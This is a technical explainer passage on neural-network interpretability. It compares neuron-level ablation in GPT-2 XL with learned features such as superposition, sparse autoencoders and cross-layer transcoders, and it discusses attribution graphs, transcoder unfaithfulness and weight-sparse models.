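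Such problems are relatively easy to avoid in the first two MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Neurons in layer 0 cannot compensate for one another at the same position. Only the attention sublayer of layer 1 could compensate before the downstream neuron reads the residual stream, and holding that sublayer's output fixed prevents this.

The neuron can still appear not to depend on either of two upstream neurons, A and B, if researchers record only whether it responds. With a bias of −2, its output for "knife" is 4. Removing either A or B alone lowers the output to 1, so "knife" stays in the category, and only removing both lowers it to zero. Researchers would see that both neurons matter if they recorded the size of the output.

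### Indirect paths and the model's output

Ordinary ablation also removes the upstream neuron's effects through other components, such as the attention sublayer between the two MLP layers. If ordinary ablation changes the downstream neuron much more than path ablation does, most of the effect is indirect and may have little to do with the connection strength between the two neurons.

Removing a neuron's output can also change the rescaling factor σ. If σ falls from 5 to 4.8, every other contribution to the downstream neuron grows by about 4%. Researchers using path ablation should therefore hold σ fixed or report the effect of its change separately.

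Later layers can cancel a change in the downstream neuron before it affects the model's output. A test of selection should therefore measure the downstream neuron's activation first. The upstream neuron may determine which tokens the downstream neuron responds to even if the model's predictions stay the same.

Even when the output changes, it can get better by one measure and worse by another. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ablating some neurons increased the average gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, but the model got fewer sums right. The researchers suspect that the ablation greatly raised the right answer's score on some sums and had little effect on others.

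## Using learned features in place of neurons

Comparing an upstream neuron with a downstream one assumes that neurons are the right units. Many researchers doubt this because they think a network stores its concepts as patterns across many neurons. In GPT-2 XL, for example, "allegations" might be one such pattern, and neuron 3721 only a small part of it.

### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across several neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being about allegations. Each pattern corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A layer with n neurons can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more that are nearly at right angles.

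For example, nine neurons can be arranged in three rows of three. If each feature gives an activation of 1 to the three neurons in a row, a column or a diagonal that wraps around the edges, there are 12 possible features, and any two share at most one neuron. With 6,400 neurons, a similar scheme would allow about 6.8 million features.

Suppose the top row represents allegations and the left column represents patents. Neuron 1 is in both and also in two diagonals, so it responds equally to four features. A downstream neuron with a weight of 1 from each neuron in the top row and a bias of −2 can still pick out allegations. Its pre-activation is 3 − 2 = 1 for allegations and at most 1 − 2 = −1 for any other single feature.

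This works only if few features are active at once. If all three columns are active, every neuron has an activation of 1, and the downstream neuron responds even though the input has nothing to do with allegations.

The top tokens of neuron 1 and the downstream neuron would overlap in the words about allegations, as they do for neurons 3721 and 121. But neuron 1 supplies only a third of the signal. The downstream neuron would be better described as responding to one feature spread over three upstream neurons.

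### A neuron as a space of subsets

In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (May 2025), Pichat and colleagues proposed an account of polysemanticity that they call "alternative, but not contradictory" to superposition. They describe each neuron as a vector space whose axes are the groups of tokens it retains from its upstream neurons. In their account, a neuron is polysemantic because these groups differ, and its axes are not at right angles because the groups are partly similar.

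A token's coordinate on an axis is its average cosine similarity to the tokens in that group:

sⱼₖ = average of cos(j, t) over all tokens t in group k

The coordinates therefore come from GPT-2 XL's embeddings. The neuron's weights matter only through the choice of upstream neurons and core tokens.

To a large extent, the two accounts regroup the same weighted sum. Suppose an input is about both allegations and patents. Neuron 1 then has an activation of 2, and neurons 2 and 3 have 1 each. Counted by neuron, the downstream sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Counted by feature, it is 3 from allegations and 1 from patents, which is also 4. In general, if the upstream activations are a sum of features with strengths a_f and directions d_f, then

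Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ = Σ_f a_f (w · d_f)

No measurement of the sum itself can favor one grouping over the other. The accounts do seem to differ in three of their predictions:

| | One feature spread over many neurons | Subsets from separate upstream neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to related tokens | The same upstream neurons contribute in similar proportions | Weaker tokens each depend mainly on one upstream neuron |
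| Removing one upstream neuron | Lowers the response to all the related tokens a little | Removes the tokens that this neuron supplies |
| More neurons in a layer | Less need to share neurons, so fewer polysemantic ones | No clear reason for fewer polysemantic neurons |

Examining the contribution vectors of a downstream neuron's core tokens would test the first prediction, and path ablation would test the second. Nobody seems to have run either test on GPT-2 XL for this purpose. Gao and colleagues have evidence related to the third. When they made their weight-sparse models wider without adding nonzero weights, the circuits for simple tasks became smaller. However, each neuron also had fewer connections, which could explain the smaller circuits under either account.

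Layer 0 is hard for the proposal to explain. It has no upstream MLP neurons to supply the axes, yet its core tokens were slightly less alike than those in layer 1 at every activation level. Its mixed categories must come from something other than subsets from upstream neurons.

### The evidence for the proposal

Pichat and colleagues predicted that tokens with higher activations would have higher coordinates on a neuron's axes. They tested this on 614 neurons in layer 1 that had at least three sufficiently large retained groups. The 10 most active core tokens had an average coordinate of .427, compared with .399 for the 10 least active. The difference was positive in 78% of the neurons and statistically significant in 23%.

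The definition averages over all tokens in a group, so the coordinate of a token in that group seems to include the token's similarity of 1 with itself. In a group of six with an average similarity of .537, this raises the token's coordinate by about .08. Averaging over three groups reduces the increase to .026, which is nearly all of the observed difference of .027. But self-similarity would contribute the full .026 only if every highly active token were in one such group and no weakly active token were in any, so it probably explains only part of the result.

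A second test used 612 neurons with exactly three groups. Pichat and colleagues averaged the coordinates at each activation rank over all these neurons, and found that the averages had rank correlations of .78 to .85 with activation. Like their earlier correlations, these are between averages, so they are weak evidence about single neurons.

The last test applied PCA to similar averages from 463 neurons with four groups each. One factor explained 93.5% of the variance, which means tokens close to one group were also close to the other three. This looks more like one axis than four, although averaging by rank would favor a single factor even if the neurons had several.

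None of this distinguishes the proposal from superposition. The most active core tokens are more alike in general, so they should be closer to almost any group of the neuron's tokens.

### How researchers learn features

If features are directions across many neurons, researchers have to find those directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations. It works in four steps:

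1. Record a vector of activations x from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a layer.
2. Compute a larger set of feature activations, f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂), where W is a table of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and g sets low values to zero.
3. Multiply each active feature by its own output vector and add up the results to reconstruct x.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty for having many active features.

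In the nine-neuron example, an input about both allegations and patents gives the activations (2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). An ideal autoencoder would turn these nine numbers into 12 feature activations, with 1 for allegations, 1 for patents and 0 for the rest.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computes them. A transcoder has the same form, but takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer, with features in place of neurons.

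A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole model. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such transcoders on an 18-layer language model, with up to 10 million features, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. About a hundred features are active at each token.

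### Linking an upstream feature to a downstream one

Researchers can calculate the connection strength between two features as they do for two neurons, using the upstream feature's output vector and the downstream feature's input weights. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has several output vectors, so researchers add up those for the layers before the downstream feature. The resulting weights are the same for every input, and many large weights connect features that are never active together.

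Features in two layers can also be linked by the similarity of their output vectors or of the inputs that activate them. High similarity suggests that two features represent the same thing, but comparing features this way is a poor way to study selection, because a downstream feature for allegations should differ from an upstream feature for legal words. Similar features may also play different roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, for example by their output vectors, but no automatic method gave all the groups they needed.

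Attribution measures the link on a particular input:

contribution = activation of the upstream feature × weight of the path to the downstream feature

The weight covers paths through attention as well as the direct path. To calculate it, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values for that input. The contributions to a feature then add up exactly to its pre-activation. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the points, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behavior. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attends to a given word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to cover this.

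### Tracing 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some features respond to the last digit of each number and others to its approximate size. One downstream feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It therefore picks out part of each upstream feature's category, as the downstream neuron in the weapons example picks out tokens that are both weapons and kitchen tools. This feature contributes to another for sums ending in 5, which combines with features for the sum's approximate size to produce the answer, 95.

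The model needs the intermediate feature because a weighted sum cannot identify a total in one step. Suppose a feature responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions of the two numbers simply add up, so its pre-activations satisfy

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The same limit prevents a neuron from passing "gun" and "spatula" while blocking both "knife" and "Tuesday".

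To check the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their original activations:

| Features changed | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Number ends in 9 | 91 |

Changing either group also suppressed the intermediate feature and the feature for sums ending in 5, but left the features for approximate size mostly intact. There is no evidence of this kind for the neuron pairs in GPT-2 XL. The answer 98 fits 9 + 9, as if the second digit had replaced the first, but by the same logic 6 + 6 would have given 92 rather than 91. The intervention is also stronger than anything a real input could cause, because these features are never negative.

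### What learned features leave out or distort

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, and the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not raise the figure.

To study a single input, researchers add back the part of the output that the transcoder misses as a fixed error term, so that the result matches the model's output exactly. But the error term has no incoming connections, so if it contained part of the signal for "allegations", the graph would show that signal's effect on a downstream feature but not where it came from. An exact match on one input also does not guarantee that the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the model, and the two may respond differently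 to a change.

Arora and colleagues list two further problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, one feature becomes several narrower ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, which they had to group by hand. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. A feature for legal words might be inactive on "allegedly" because that word has its own feature. The gap would look like selection by the network, even though the auxiliary model had created it.

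Replacing neurons with learned features does not necessarily make the connections few enough to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* estimates that nearly half of the connections among learned features and other units help the model's predictions at least slightly. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would require only about 2.4% of the connections, but that is still nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

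The auxiliary model can also change the links themselves. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested this in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same behavior. Suppose A activates B, and B activates C. Because a transcoder feature contributes to all later layers, a feature for A can write the outputs of both B and C. The link from B to C then disappears from the graph, even though changing B in the original model would still change C.

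### Learned features on a known mechanism

Researchers already understand, in terms of neurons, how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna and colleagues found in 2023 that some of its MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the analysis using the features of a cross-layer transcoder instead of neurons. The transcoder had 589,824 features, about 79 of which were active at a time.

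The researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose features that strongly affected the model's output after "1711", and then varied the starting year:

| Feature | Starting years for which it has an effect | Ending years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | All, with little difference between them | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
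| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |

These features are less clearly about "greater than" than the neurons are. The first promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90, and the last favors small numbers. Another feature promotes even-numbered years after odd-numbered ones and also responds to phrases such as "pros and cons".

The comparison is somewhat biased against the features, because choosing them from a single starting year favors those that work only near 11. Goodfire also measured only each feature's effect on the output, not its interactions with other features. Still, the neurons and the learned features divide the same computation differently, so a narrow category in one description may have no counterpart in the other.

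### The case for keeping neurons

Using neurons requires no auxiliary model, so there is no reconstruction error. The main argument against them has been that circuits of neurons are too large to understand. Arora and colleagues found that the circuits were so large partly because earlier comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, which are dimensions of the residual stream. Using the activations of the neurons themselves made circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect results on subject-verb agreement, similar to the results with sparse autoencoders.

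They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" could change the model's first choice. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

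However, small circuits of neurons don't rule out superposition. In the nine-neuron example, three neurons are enough to detect allegations, although each responds to four features. The neurons in a small circuit for one task can have unrelated roles in other tasks. Selecting 23 neurons by their labels also doesn't show what the other 234 do.

### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train models whose neurons are easier to understand. In the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. In the circuit that closes quotation marks, the two MLP neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. It is possible to list nearly everything that affects these neurons, which can't be done in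 GPT-2 XL.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and some of their neurons are still polysemantic. To apply the approach to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

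The small circuits may be misleading, though. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size but found problems with the method that extracts the circuits. The method searches for a small set of units that can perform a task when all other units are removed. It found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The circuit for the real task, predicting "he" or "she", had about 10 units.

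Removing the rest of the model could also change a unit's category. One unit had positive activations on male names in the full model but negative activations on female names in the extracted circuit. A match between an upstream and a downstream unit in such a circuit may therefore not exist in the full model.

Drori points out that these results concern the extraction method, not sparse training itself. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the problem by removing one weight at a time from the full model. They compared a sparse and an ordinary model of the same design, both trained by Drori on simple stories. For 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one, they found a short description of when the weight matters that held up on new text. Sparse training thus made single connections easier to explain, but about nine in ten still had no such description.
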